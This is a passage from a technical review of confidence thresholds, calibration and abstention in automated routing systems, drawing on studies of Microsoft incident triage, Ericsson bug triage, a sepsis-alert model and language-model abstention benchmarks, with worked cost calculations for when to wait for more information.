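Microsoft researchers ran a test much like a snapshot replay, described in *Continuous Incident Triage for Large-Scale Online Service Systems* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2019). They first looked at six months of incidents in eight of the company's systems. On-call engineers initially assigned an average of 27.3% of incidents to the wrong team, with rates ranging from 5.43% to 68.26% across the systems. Engineers then discussed where the misassigned incidents belonged, and it took an average of 11.32 discussion items for an incident to reach the right team. This is the mean of the eight systems' averages, which ranged from 6.42 to 20.55.

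Sending an incident to the wrong team causes long delays. *An Empirical Investigation of Incident Triage for Online Service Systems*, an earlier study of 20 Microsoft systems by Chen, He and colleagues, found that when an incident was reassigned, it took about ten times as long on average to reach the right team. So a lot of new information about these incidents arrives while there is still time to use it.

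The researchers' program, DeepCT, is a neural network that predicts the responsible team again after every discussion item. It also uses the incident's title, summary, and details such as which monitor and device it came from. They trained it on four months of incidents from 14 systems, with about 2,000 teams in total, and tested it on the following two months. They compared it with two versions of an existing model, one trained only on titles and summaries and the other on complete discussions. All three received the same discussion items in the test.

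| Accuracy after | 1 item | 2 items | 3 items | 4 items | 5 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCT | 64.1% | 68.6% | 70.9% | 72.2% | 72.9% |
| Existing model, trained without discussions | 53.5% | 54.4% | 54.9% | 55.1% | 55.2% |
| Existing model, trained on complete discussions | 47.3% | 56.2% | 60.8% | 63.9% | 65.0% |

DeepCT gained 8.8 percentage points between the first item and the fifth, with more than three quarters of that gain coming by the third. This fits DeepTriage's finding that the first three entries matter most. A company whose discussions are similar has little reason to wait for a long discussion.

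The other two rows show how training affects a model's use of new information. The version trained without discussions gained only 1.7 points from them because it had never learned what engineers' remarks imply about the responsible team. Ericsson's TRR might do no better if someone added the pre-screeners' notes to its input without retraining it. The version trained on complete discussions started out worst, probably because it had learned to rely on evidence that wasn't available yet.

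DeepCT avoids both problems through its training. It receives each discussion one item at a time, and the training penalises its errors after every item. When the researchers penalised only the last prediction, accuracy fell, especially for predictions made after just one or two items. The equivalent for a staged threshold is to train on snapshots from both moments, so the model learns from new reports without notes and from older ones with them.

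DeepCT always returns the team with the highest probability, so it can't abstain. An operator could apply a threshold to the probabilities, but Chen and colleagues don't report coverage or accuracy at different confidence levels, so it is unclear how many leftover incidents would pass the threshold after three items. The figures are also averages over all incidents, and leftover cases are probably harder. In the earlier Microsoft study, six existing routing methods found the right team for 32 to 71% of all incidents, but for only 17 to 52% of those that people had first sent to the wrong team.

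Some of the discussion may also have come too late to be useful. If an engineer sends an incident to the right team immediately, every later discussion item is written after the decision, and that team may have written most of them. Chen and colleagues don't say whether they left such items out of the test. If the test included them, part of DeepCT's improvement comes from incidents that were already with the right team. Even after five items, DeepCT was only about as accurate as the on-call engineers were at the start, when they were right 72.7% of the time, though in a different selection of systems.

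The researchers also tried DeepCT on bug reports from Eclipse, an open-source programming tool. These resemble Ericsson's fault reports more than automatic alerts do. DeepCT had 564 developers to choose from, and its accuracy rose from 27.0% after one comment to 32.9% after three.

### Triangle: fetching the evidence

*Triangle* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer Microsoft system that looks for more information itself instead of waiting for engineers to discuss an incident. Separate language-model agents represent the company's teams. One agent selects several candidate teams. Each candidate's agent then searches its team's monitoring data, summarises whatever seems related to the incident and shares the summary with the others. The agents then vote, and if one team gets more than half of the votes, Triangle assigns the incident to it. Otherwise it adds the new findings to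 the incident and tries again with other candidates, for up to five rounds.

The vote acts as a threshold. If a round produces no majority, the system abstains and tries again with more information. This system is closer to the design proposed at Ericsson than the other routing systems described here.

Yu and colleagues tested Triangle on three months of incidents, using the previous twelve months as its source of past cases. It found the right team for 54.7% of incidents with one assignment and for 91.7% within five. Some of this increase comes from having five chances to pick the right team instead of one. But a version that had the same number of tries and fetched no data improved only from 49.6% to 65.8%. The fetched evidence therefore added 5.1 points with one assignment and 25.9 points with five, so it seems to have helped most with the incidents that were hard to place.

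In the same test, DeepCT went from 43.4% to 67.6%, although it received the engineers' real discussions and Triangle didn't. Fetched evidence can apparently replace much of what people would have written. But Triangle also uses a much more capable language model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the evidence.

Agreement among a majority of agents is not a calibrated confidence score. Yu and colleagues don't report how many incidents each round settled or how often a majority was wrong, so readers can't calculate the selective risk of stopping after the first round. Triangle also drops the candidates from a failed round before it selects new ones, so if the right team narrowly misses a majority, the next round starts without it. A second attempt with a confidence threshold would keep that team as a candidate and test whether the new evidence made it more likely.

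Microsoft has used Triangle in production. In six services, its first assignment was right for 64 to 97% of incidents, and the average time until the right team started work fell by 18 to 91% compared with the three months before. Other changes in those months may have contributed to the improvement. In the service with 64% accuracy, incident descriptions came from monitoring templates and contained little context.

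Yu and colleagues also noticed that Triangle did better for teams whose old incident records contained explicit reasons, such as why a log had convinced engineers that a fault wasn't theirs. A pre-screener who can't say where a report belongs may therefore still help by explaining why it doesn't belong to their own module. *Intelligent Triage* (2026) describes another Azure system built around such reasoning, which a language model extracts as "triage rules". During more than six months of operation, the system raised accuracy by 10 percentage points and shortened the time needed to get incidents under control.

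### COMPOSER-LLM: reading the notes in uncertain cases

The clearest test of combining a threshold with a second look comes from two emergency departments at the University of California San Diego. Every hour, a model called COMPOSER estimates how likely a patient is to develop sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to an infection) within the next four hours. It uses vital signs, laboratory results and other structured data, but not doctors' notes. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes adding a language model that reads the notes when COMPOSER is uncertain.

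The combined system, COMPOSER-LLM, sounds an alarm immediately if the score is 0.75 or more, and does nothing if it is below 0.5. For scores in between, the language model searches all the patient's notes so far for a fixed list of signs and symptoms, such as fever or a suspected bacterial infection. A statistical formula then ranks severe sepsis and 18 illnesses that resemble it, such as heart failure and influenza, by how well they fit these findings. The alarm sounds if severe sepsis is among the top five and the language model has found a suspected bacterial infection. The hospital needed the language model only about ten times a day.

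The researchers ran the system on live data from 1 May to 15 June 2024. The prospective group had 754 emergency visits, 139 of them by patients with sepsis. Sensitivity is the share of septic patients for whom the system sounded an alarm, and precision is the share of alarms that were correct.

| Prospective group | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| COMPOSER alone, threshold 0.6 | 70.8% | 25.1% |
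| With notes, sepsis likelihood only | 70.5% | 36.3% |
| With notes, ranking of 19 conditions (COMPOSER-LLM) | 70.8% | 58.2% |

Precision more than doubled while sensitivity stayed the same. By these figures, to catch 98 patients with sepsis, COMPOSER alone raised false alarms for about 290 patients and COMPOSER-LLM for about 70. On older data, precision similarly rose from 22.6% to 52.9%, while sensitivity fell slightly, from 72.9% to 72.1%.

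The two systems differed in their thresholds as well as in their use of notes. COMPOSER alone sounded an alarm at 0.6, and raising that to 0.75 would probably have improved precision without any notes, but it would also have missed many more septic patients. On the older data, the researchers tried a version that sounded an alarm at 0.75 or more and, for scores between 0.5 and 0.75, simply asked the language model whether the patient had sepsis. It caught only 34.4% of septic patients. Alarms at 0.75 or more can't have caught more than that on their own, so more than half of COMPOSER-LLM's correct alarms must have come from the range in which it read the notes. This version had the same notes and language model as COMPOSER-LLM, so its result also shows how much depends on the way a system uses new information.

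The precision of 58.2% is probably too high, because Shashikumar and colleagues counted right and wrong alarms differently. If a patient had sepsis, an alarm counted as right when severe sepsis ranked anywhere in the top five, but if a patient didn't, it counted as false only when severe sepsis ranked first. If severe sepsis ranked third for a patient without it, a nurse would get a false alarm that the precision figure leaves out. The version that calculated only the likelihood of sepsis produced no ranking, so this rule didn't apply, and its precision was 36.3%. That is a more cautious estimate of what the notes add, although it comes from a simpler method.

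The sensitivity figures are also limited because the study included only patients who scored above 0.5 at least once, which left out any septic patients whom COMPOSER never classified as at risk.

COMPOSER-LLM is meant to alert nurses, but they never saw its alarms during the test. Shashikumar and colleagues didn't measure whether patients did better. Two doctors from the research team reviewed 50 of the false alarms and agreed that 31 of the patients had a suspected bacterial infection at the time. Some of the false alarms might therefore have been useful, but the review doesn't show that anyone would have received better treatment.

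The test also doesn't show that waiting is worthwhile. The language model reads notes that doctors have already written, so its second look can immediately follow the first. If there is no note yet, an alarm for an uncertain patient may come later, which the researchers list as a limitation. In the live test, the language model could also read unfinished notes. Half of the septic patients in the prospective group developed sepsis within 2.3 hours of arriving, so a note that arrives an hour later may be too late. Fault reports can usually wait until morning, but in an emergency department, any calculation of whether to wait has to include the risk of delay.

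### When more information doesn't help

*Improving Bug Triaging with High Confidence Predictions at Ericsson* (Sarkar, Rigby and Bartalos, 2019) found that a simple model using the text and a few fields of each bug report routed about 79% of bugs correctly, and that adding logs and alarms didn't improve this. When the model acted only on confident predictions, it routed 62% of the bugs, and 90% of those went to the right place.

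The result for logs seems to conflict with the results from Triangle, which gained a great deal from them. The difference may come from how the systems extract information. Triangle's agents look for events related to the incident and summarise them, and COMPOSER-LLM searches for symptoms that doctors selected in advance. Sarkar and colleagues added the log data to a much simpler model, which had to learn which parts mattered. Alternatively, the written descriptions at Ericsson may already have contained most of the useful information in the logs. A current language model might find more in the same logs, but no published study has tested this.

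An unchanged average also doesn't rule out a benefit for the leftover cases. At 62% coverage, the model abstains on 38% of reports. If the logs improved its accuracy on those by 5 percentage points and made no difference to the rest, overall accuracy would rise by only 1.9 points, which is easy to overlook. To find out whether logs or notes would make a second attempt worthwhile, a company should therefore replay the leftover cases separately, with and without the extra information.

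## Getting a confidence score that a threshold can use

A system decides by comparing a confidence score with a threshold, whatever information it waits for. Calibration and ranking make the score useful. Good ranking means that right answers usually get higher scores than wrong ones.

### Ranking without calibration, and calibration without ranking

For the same hundred fault reports, in the same five groups of 20, two other programs choose the same departments as the original program but attach different scores.

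| Right answers out of 20 | Original program | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| 17 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| 15 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| 12 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| 8 | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.95 |

Program A gives every report a score of 0.71. Since 71 of the 100 answers are right, it is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't rank the reports. Program B puts the groups in the right order, but its scores for most of them are far too high.

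With the same costs as before, Chow's rule sets the threshold at 0.8. Program A then routes nothing, which takes 1,200 minutes of staff time, and Program B routes everything, which takes 1,740. The original program takes 960. With enough past cases, a company could find that a threshold of 0.98 works best for Program B and reduces its time to 960 minutes too. No threshold can do this for Program A, because it has to act on every report or on none.

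A threshold chosen from data needs good ranking but not calibration. One computed from costs does need calibration, at least near the threshold, because the formula treats the score as a probability. Calibration without ranking still has some value. It kept Program A from routing all the reports, which would have been worse than routing none, but it couldn't save the coordinators any work.

### Recalibration on held-out cases

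A company can correct badly calibrated scores using held-out cases, which are settled cases that the model didn't see in training. The simplest method, histogram binning, groups these cases by score and replaces each score with the share of right answers in its group. Program B's 0.98 would become 0.85. Isotonic regression instead fits a curve that never falls as the original score rises. Temperature scaling divides the model's raw score z for each label by a constant T before turning the raw scores into probabilities:

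probability of label k = exp(z_k/T) ÷ sum of exp(z_j/T) over all labels j

A value of T above 1 makes the model less confident. The company picks the T that fits the held-out cases best.

None of this improves the ranking much. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) point out in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* that if recalibration keeps the cases in the same order, the system acts on the same cases as before at any given coverage and makes the same errors. They advise against histogram binning for selective prediction because it can make the ranking worse. If every score between 0.8 and 0.9 becomes 0.85, the scores no longer separate the safer cases in that range from the riskier ones.

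Temperature scaling can change the order of reports by confidence when there are more than two labels. Suppose one report fits two departments almost equally well and no others, while another favours one department over nineteen equally unlikely ones. The model might give its first choices scores of 0.62 and 0.64. With T = 2, these become 0.56 and 0.23, and the order reverses. Such changes usually matter little. When Rabanser and Papernot tried temperature scaling on CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 categories, it improved calibration a lot but left the trade-off between accuracy and coverage almost the same.

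The usual measure of calibration, expected calibration error, does not capture this difference. It groups cases by score and averages the gap between score and accuracy, weighted by group size. Program A has a perfect calibration error of 0 and Program B has a poor 0.26, although a company could use only Program B.

### The risk-coverage curve

The risk-coverage curve shows how well a score ranks. For the original program, it runs through these points:

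| Coverage | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective risk | 5% | 10% | 15% | 21% | 29% |
| Selective risk with perfect ranking | 0% | 0% | 0% | 11% | 29% |

Program B has the same curve as the original. Program A's curve is flat at 29% because it can reach partial coverage only by picking reports at random. The table's last row is the benchmark that Rabanser and Papernot use. A perfect score would place all 71 right answers above all 29 wrong ones, so the program could route 71 reports without a mistake.

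Several measures reduce the curve to a single number. The area under it is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage, here about 16% if we average the five points. Perfect ranking would give 8%, so the excess is 8 percentage points. Another common measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. AUROC is 0.76 for the original program and Program B, and 0.5 (chance level) for Program A.

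Rabanser and Papernot summarise the known weaknesses of these measures. A more accurate model gets a better plain area even if it ranks cases no better. AUROC avoids this, but the model with the higher AUROC can still have the worse risk-coverage curve. A newer measure, AUGRC, counts errors as a share of all cases instead of only those acted on, so a few very confident cases can't dominate the result. A company that expects to act on 30 or 40% of its reports should look at that part of the curve first, because a model with a better average can still be worse there.

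The distance from the benchmark has several causes, and better scoring can remove only some of them. Rabanser and Papernot distinguish ambiguity in the cases themselves, limits of the model, wrong ranking, too few test cases, and a mixture of imperfect training and changed conditions. The ambiguity they call irreducible is irreducible only for a given input. If a report's text fits two departments equally well, no score can indicate which is right. An engineer's note changes the input, so a second attempt can avoid errors that a better score on the first attempt would not have prevented.

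### Scores from ordinary classifiers

The traditional confidence score is the highest probability the model assigns to any label, which requires no extra computation. Jürgens and colleagues compared it with more elaborate scores on molecule identification and found it a strong baseline.

They also found that a score works best when it measures uncertainty about the decision the system will make. Their model predicts 4,096 yes-or-no features of a molecule, then picks the best match from a list of candidates. Uncertainty about the features poorly predicted whether the chosen candidate was right. This is plausible, because many features can be uncertain even when only one candidate fits. Similarly, a program may be unable to identify the cause of a fault but still have high confidence that it belongs to the radio department.

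*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) uses a confidence score that may violate this principle. Its system splits a scientific claim into conditions and accepts the claim only if the evidence supports every critical one. But the score comes from the critical condition with the clearest evidence, so a claim with one well-supported condition and one barely supported condition gets a high score. Abstaining on low scores still reduced errors substantially at moderate coverage, and it made more difference than the choice among six language models.

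Agreement among several models usually ranks predictions better than a single model's probability. In Rabanser and Papernot's tests, averaging five networks trained from different random starting points brought the curve closest to perfect ranking. Training and running five models takes about five times as much computation, though this would hardly matter for a simple text classifier like Ericsson's. Rabanser describes a version that needs less computation and compares one model's predictions at different points in its training.

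Jürgens and colleagues found less support for using disagreement alone as a score, since the amount by which their models disagreed did not improve selective prediction. The best score overall combined disagreement with the uncertainty within each model's prediction. Combining them makes sense because five models can agree perfectly that a report is equally likely to belong to either of two departments.

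### Scores from language models

A language model that reads a fault report and writes the name of a department doesn't automatically produce a usable confidence score. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) sorts 27 methods for producing one into three families. Ten use the probabilities of the tokens, the pieces of words that the model writes. Thirteen use repeated sampling, where the model answers the same question several times and the score reflects how often the answers agree. In the other four, the model judges its own answer, for instance by stating a percentage. In one of these, P(True), the model is asked whether its answer is true, and the probability it gives to "true" can be used as the score.

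A model's stated confidence is the easiest score to obtain and often the least useful. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, state close to maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage. The spread of their token probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones much better.

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compares stated confidence with agreement among ten sampled answers, using 842 questions put to small Qwen2.5 models. After recalibration, stated confidence had the lower calibration error, 0.037 against 0.070. But like Program A, it achieved this by staying near the models' average accuracy of 28%. In nine of the ten combinations of model and question type, it never exceeded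 0.5, so a system with a threshold of 0.8 would never have acted on those questions. Agreement among the samples separated right from wrong answers about twice as well, as measured by how much accuracy varies with the score.

The wording of the question also changed the stated scores. Ghosh and colleagues asked for confidence as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five phrases, and as a choice between answering and passing when a wrong answer would lose points. The three measures barely correlated. When a model could pass, it did so on 27% of the questions where it had rated its answer at least 90 out of 100. A company that relies on stated confidence should therefore recalibrate whenever it edits the prompt.

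Operators can also tell the model the threshold and let it decide when to abstain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposed stating such confidence targets in test instructions. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tried this on twelve versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 barely changed abstention, and lowered it by 0.8 percentage points when it should have increased, so the models were responding to the explicit option to abstain and ignoring the threshold.

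Larger models respond to the stated threshold somewhat better, but they too depend on the prompt's wording. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 3 27B was given a prompt written for GPT-4o and abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the stated threshold reached 80%. The researchers had to try 20 paraphrases to find wording that worked reliably.

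It is safer to have the model produce a score and let ordinary software compare it with the threshold. Raising the threshold then can't increase coverage, however the model responds to its instructions. When Moon did this with recalibrated P(True) scores, the results at a threshold of 0.5 were better than with the "I abstain" line. But when he recalibrated on one set of trivia questions and used the scores on another, the results at 0.75 were worse than with that line. This happened even though both sets contained short factual questions, so a company shouldn't expect a published calibration to work on its fault reports.

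Extra training can improve these scores. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tests a training method called CalibSFT. When stated scores were averaged over several answers that agreed, CalibSFT cut calibration error from 17.6 to 9.7 percentage points on questions like those in training. On other kinds of questions, it cut the error from 30.5 to 18.2 points, which is still almost twice the error on familiar ones.

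### How well current models abstain

The best models have become much better at declining to answer. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced a test of difficult factual questions in November 2025, the leading models gave only slightly more right answers than wrong ones. On the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon has a net score of 54 (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones). This version is harder for most models because it leaves out questions that had become too easy.

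High accuracy and good abstention don't always go together. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy in the test at 68%, but its net score is 46, so it must be wrong on about 22% of the questions. Gemini 4 Carbon gives a wrong answer to only 11% of the questions it doesn't get right. If we ignore partly right answers, the published figures translate into coverage and selective risk as follows:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Coverage | Selective risk |
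|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 90% | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 63% | 7% |

If a wrong answer is five times as bad as a declined one, as in the fault report example, Carbon's results carry about half the penalty of Fable's. This comparison is based on the models' own choices about when to answer. An operator might get a lower selective risk from Fable too by applying an external threshold to a good confidence score, but the test doesn't measure that.

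Models that carry out tasks seem to have more trouble abstaining. *AgentAbstain* (2026) gave 17 models some tasks that they should complete and others that they should decline. On average, the models completed 80.6% of the first group and declined 59.1% of the second. Only Claude Opus 4.7 did better at declining than at completing. Gemini 3 Flash completed 91.7% of the first group but declined only 43.6% of the second. Newer models have come out since this test in July 2026.

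Longer reasoning does not replace new information. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested models on instructions for robots, some of which were impossible or ambiguous. When an instruction could refer to several objects in the picture, the models abstained only 2.6% of the time. Models in the GPT 5.4 family abstained less often when they reasoned more, perhaps because they found a plausible reading and went ahead with it. *PhantomBench* (2026) cites similar findings that training models to reason makes them worse at abstaining. If a company reran its leftover reports with more reasoning, some scores might rise without any new information about the faults.

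### Cases unlike anything in training

A classifier divides its probability among the labels it was trained on. If Ericsson created a department for a new product, a program trained on older reports would still assign reports about that product to one of the old departments, and familiar words in the text might lead to a very high confidence score. Recalibration wouldn't fix this, because the held-out cases would contain no reports about the new product either.

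Systems can guard against this with a second test that ignores the answer and measures how much the case resembles the training data. COMPOSER, the sepsis model that COMPOSER-LLM later built on, has such a test. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*, describe how it works:

1. A neural network condenses the patient's measurements for the hour into a short list of numbers.
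2. The system compares this list with two stored sets of examples from training, one from hours with sepsis and one from hours without. The researchers chose examples without too much missing data or too large a prediction error.
3. For each set, it calculates what share of the stored examples are at least as unusual as the new patient. If a set has 1,000 examples and only 30 are that unusual, the share is 3%.
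4. If the share is 5% or less for both sets, the system labels the patient "indeterminate" and gives no sepsis score. Otherwise it calculates the score as usual.

With two sets, the researchers could control separately how often the model rejects septic and non-septic patients. They tested the model on six groups from intensive care units and emergency departments at two American hospital systems, with 515,720 patients in total, including those used for training. The model labelled roughly 20% of the hours without sepsis as indeterminate, but only 8% of the hours with sepsis. The AUC, which measures how well the score separates patients who develop sepsis from those who don't, was between 0.925 and 0.953.

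COMPOSER scores patients every hour, so an indeterminate patient gets another attempt with newer measurements. This seems to work well. In the median group, only 1.1% of septic patients were indeterminate in every hour that counted towards predicting their sepsis. The study doesn't report how often patients became scorable because of new measurements rather than the passing of time or a worsening illness. The paper also says it isn't obvious what staff should do about an indeterminate patient, and suggests that the system could recommend further laboratory tests in some cases.

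The evidence that abstention reduced false alarms is weaker than it first appears. In the second hospital system's intensive care units, COMPOSER raised 0.043 false alarms per patient-hour, compared with 0.296 for an ordinary neural network, a reduction of about 85%. But the ordinary network also lacked COMPOSER's method of giving less weight to old measurements, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of abstaining. The false-alarm rates are also inconsistent with the reported precision, which was 24.3% for COMPOSER and 23.0% for the network. With nearly seven times as many false alarms, the network could have had similar precision only by raising nearly seven times as many correct alarms. That is impossible, because COMPOSER already detected 79% of the septic hours. The network's precision and false-alarm figures probably come from different thresholds or ways of counting.

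A system needs both a resemblance test and a confidence score, because a report can look ordinary and still fit two departments equally well.

### When a higher threshold makes decisions worse

Raising the threshold normally leaves the system with safer cases. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* works out when this fails. Take any two scores a and b, with a below b. Accuracy among the cases scored from a up to b must be no higher than accuracy among all the cases scored b or more:

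accuracy(a ≤ score < b) ≤ accuracy(score ≥ b)

The paper proves that raising the threshold never lowers accuracy if and only if this holds for every such pair. Moving the threshold from a to b removes the cases in between, which raises average accuracy only if those cases were less accurate than average. The earlier example, in which the program was wrong on five of its 20 most confident reports, does not meet this condition, which is why the higher threshold gave lower accuracy.

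A stricter condition requires that the program is never less likely to be right on a case with a higher score than on one with a lower score. The paper notes that the first condition can hold without this one. Its example involves only a negligible share of cases, but the share can be much larger. Suppose 20 reports score 0.9, 20 score 0.8 and 20 score 0.7, and the program is right on 19, 12 and 15 of them, respectively. Accuracy rises with the threshold, from 77% to 78% to 95%, so the first condition holds. Yet at a threshold of 0.8, the program routes the group with 12 right answers and leaves the group with 15 in the queue. Program A meets both conditions without ranking anything. A company can therefore use the first condition to test for harm, but it needs to look at accuracy in each range of scores to find out whether the threshold is useful.

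The paper suggests checking the stricter condition with a rank correlation between score and accuracy, but its results show that this isn't enough. It tested whether predictions on MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, improve when a system abstains on its least certain ones. The confidence score was based on how many earlier ratings the system had for the user or film.

| Typical error when abstaining on | 0% | 10% | 25% |
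|---|---|---|---|
| New users | 1.057 | 1.027 | 1.012 |
| Later ratings, score from number of ratings | 1.027 | 1.021 | 1.035 |
| Later ratings, score from agreement of five models | 1.024 | 1.008 | 1.001 |

For new users, abstaining more always helped. For ratings made later than the training data, it helped at first but eventually made the predictions worse than with no abstention. The correlation was positive in both cases, at 0.061 and 0.043 respectively. For new films, the correlation was only 0.015, but abstaining still helped at almost every level of abstention.

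The paper attributes the pattern to the source of the uncertainty. A count of past ratings shows where the system lacks data, but not whose taste has changed. Updating the relationship between score and accuracy with recent ratings didn't help, because the score still couldn't identify the people whose taste had changed. Agreement among five models worked better but didn't fully remove the problem. The evidence for failure comes mainly from this one collection of ratings, and all the paper's tests used past data.

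The conditions held in a test on 10,000 hospital stays, where a model assigned each patient to one of twelve care pathways. Accuracy rose steadily from 23% in the lowest range of scores to 94% in the highest. Even so, at a threshold of 0.8, the system acted on only 3% of the stays, and it was right on 93% of those.

A failed check can also have a simple fix. In advertising data from the company Criteo, users in the lowest tier of a score with hand-set weights bought something 9.3% of the time, compared with 6.9% for users in the middle tier. A basic statistical model using the same data put the tiers in the right order.

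### A separate check for each attempt

A score that works on the first attempt may not work on the second, partly because the text is different. A model trained mostly on short original reports may become too confident just because an engineer's note adds more words that the model associates with a department. The note could also mention departments that the engineer has ruled out.

The second attempt also sees only the cases left over from the first, which can spoil the calibration even if the model handles the notes well. Suppose a company recalibrates the second score on all its past reports with their notes included. A hundred of them score 0.9, and the program is right on 90. But 70 of the hundred had already passed the threshold on the first attempt, and the program is right on 67 of those. In real use, those 70 would never reach the second attempt. The program is right on only 23 of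 the other 30, or 77%, so the company would expect a 10% error rate on them and get 23%.

Lower accuracy also affects measured calibration. If a model gives every answer a confidence of q and is right on a share a of them, where a is no higher than q, its calibration error is q − a. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, use this example to show that a model's calibration error can grow just because the questions are harder. They found that calibration rankings of language models often reversed once they controlled for accuracy. The original program is right on 71 of the hundred reports, but on only 35 (58%) of the 60 it leaves in the queue at a threshold of 0.8. A program that gave the same answers, but with a confidence of 0.8 on every report, would have a calibration error of 9 points on the full set and 22 on those 60.

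Measuring calibration over both attempts together can hide such problems. A model can be too confident about one group of cases and not confident enough about another, and the errors cancel out when the groups are pooled. In the hospital test in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, calibration error was 0.070 for patients with little data and 0.037 for the others, but only 0.032 for everyone together.

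To avoid this, the company can recalibrate using only the second scores of leftover cases that were still open at the second attempt in a snapshot replay. If there are too few of these cases to recalibrate reliably, it can use all cases and include both the first and second scores, so that it can estimate how much to lower a second score of 0.9 for a report that first scored 0.55. It should recalibrate again whenever it changes the first threshold, because that changes which cases are left over.

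## Working out the first and second thresholds from costs

With calibrated scores, a company can calculate both thresholds from the costs of mistakes, manual handling and delay. Chow's rule gives the threshold for the second attempt, because if the system abstains at that point, the case goes straight to a person. The cost of abstaining at the first attempt depends on what the system will do at the second, so the company calculates the second threshold first.

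### From the last attempt to the first

As before, e is the cost of a wrong action, h is the cost of the fallback and p is the calibrated confidence in the program's answer. At the last attempt, the system should act if

p ≥ 1 − h/e

At the first attempt, it has three options:

| Option | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Act now | (1 − p)e |
| Hand over to a person now | h |
| Wait for the second attempt | w + V |

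Here w is the cost of the delay, and V is the expected cost after the second attempt. If the second score is p₂, the system will then choose the cheaper of acting and handing over, so

V = the average of min((1 − p₂)e, h) over the scores that p₂ might take

Suppose that waiting is cheaper than handing over, so that w + V is less than h. The system should then act immediately only if acting costs no more than waiting:

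(1 − p)e ≤ w + V

p ≥ 1 − (w + V)/e

When w + V is less than h, this threshold is higher than 1 − h/e, so a system that will get another chance should require more confidence to act the first time. If w + V is greater than h, waiting isn't worthwhile. Both thresholds are then 1 − h/e, and cases below that should go to a person immediately.

The formula also limits how much a second attempt can save. V can't be negative, so waiting can be better than handing the case over only if the delay costs less than the fallback. If people handle cases cheaply and well, trying again can save little.

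The same reasoning works for more than two attempts. Foo and Chang (2026), in *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction*, apply it to patients who might have several rounds of tests. They start with the last round, where the doctor has to decide, and calculate the expected cost of deciding then. In the round before that, the doctor should order the next test only if its cost plus the expected cost afterwards is less than the expected cost of deciding immediately. They repeat this comparison for each earlier round, back to the first.

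### A report with a score of 0.75

The earlier estimates from Ericsson can illustrate the calculation, although they don't show what the company's thresholds should be. A misrouted report wastes 300 minutes, and h is 81 minutes (6 for the work and 75 for the coordinators' mistakes), so the last threshold is 0.73.

*Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) also defines the cost of asking an expert as a fixed cost plus a weighted cost for the expert's mistakes. The weight can differ from the cost of the program's own mistakes. At Ericsson, engineers can at least ask a coordinator why they received a report. If that reduced the cost of a coordinator's mistake to 200 minutes, h would be 56 and the last threshold would rise to 0.81.

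Now suppose that a report arrives with a score of 0.75 for the radio department, and that a pre-screener will add a note. There is a 60% chance that the note will raise the score to 0.95 and a 40% chance that it will lower it to 0.45. If the score rises, the program will route the report, at an expected cost of 0.05 × 300 = 15 minutes. If it falls, no other department can score more than 0.55, so the program will hand the report over at a cost of 81 minutes. This gives

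V = 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 81 = 41.4 minutes

| | Delay costs 10 minutes | Delay costs 40 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 75 | 75 |
| Hand over now | 81 | 81 |
| Wait | 51.4 | 81.4 |

If the delay loses 10 minutes, the program should wait. The first threshold for this report is then 1 − 51.4/300 = 0.83, well above the last threshold of 0.73. If the delay loses 40 minutes, the program should route the report immediately. Waiting and routing immediately have the same expected loss when the delay loses 33.6 minutes.

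The two possible later scores average 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.75, which is the current score. They must match because, as Foo and Chang explain, a program that expects a note to raise its confidence in the radio department on average should already be more confident in that department. Anyone who makes up later scores should check that they average out to the current one, or waiting will look better than it is. This check applies to the probability of one particular answer. The program's highest score can rise on average, because a note may point to a different department.

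If the coordinators never made mistakes, h would be 6 minutes, and a delay counted as 10 minutes would never be worthwhile. The argument for a second attempt at Ericsson therefore depends heavily on the coordinators' error rate on the leftover cases, which may be higher than their average.

The 300 minutes is the low end of a manager's estimate of 5 to 10 hours. At 600 minutes, the last threshold only rises from 0.73 to 0.74, because the cost of the coordinators' mistakes also doubles. But the highest delay cost worth accepting roughly doubles, from 34 minutes to 70. A company with only a rough idea of e may therefore know its last threshold quite well and still be unsure whether to wait.

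### Why one first threshold is an approximation

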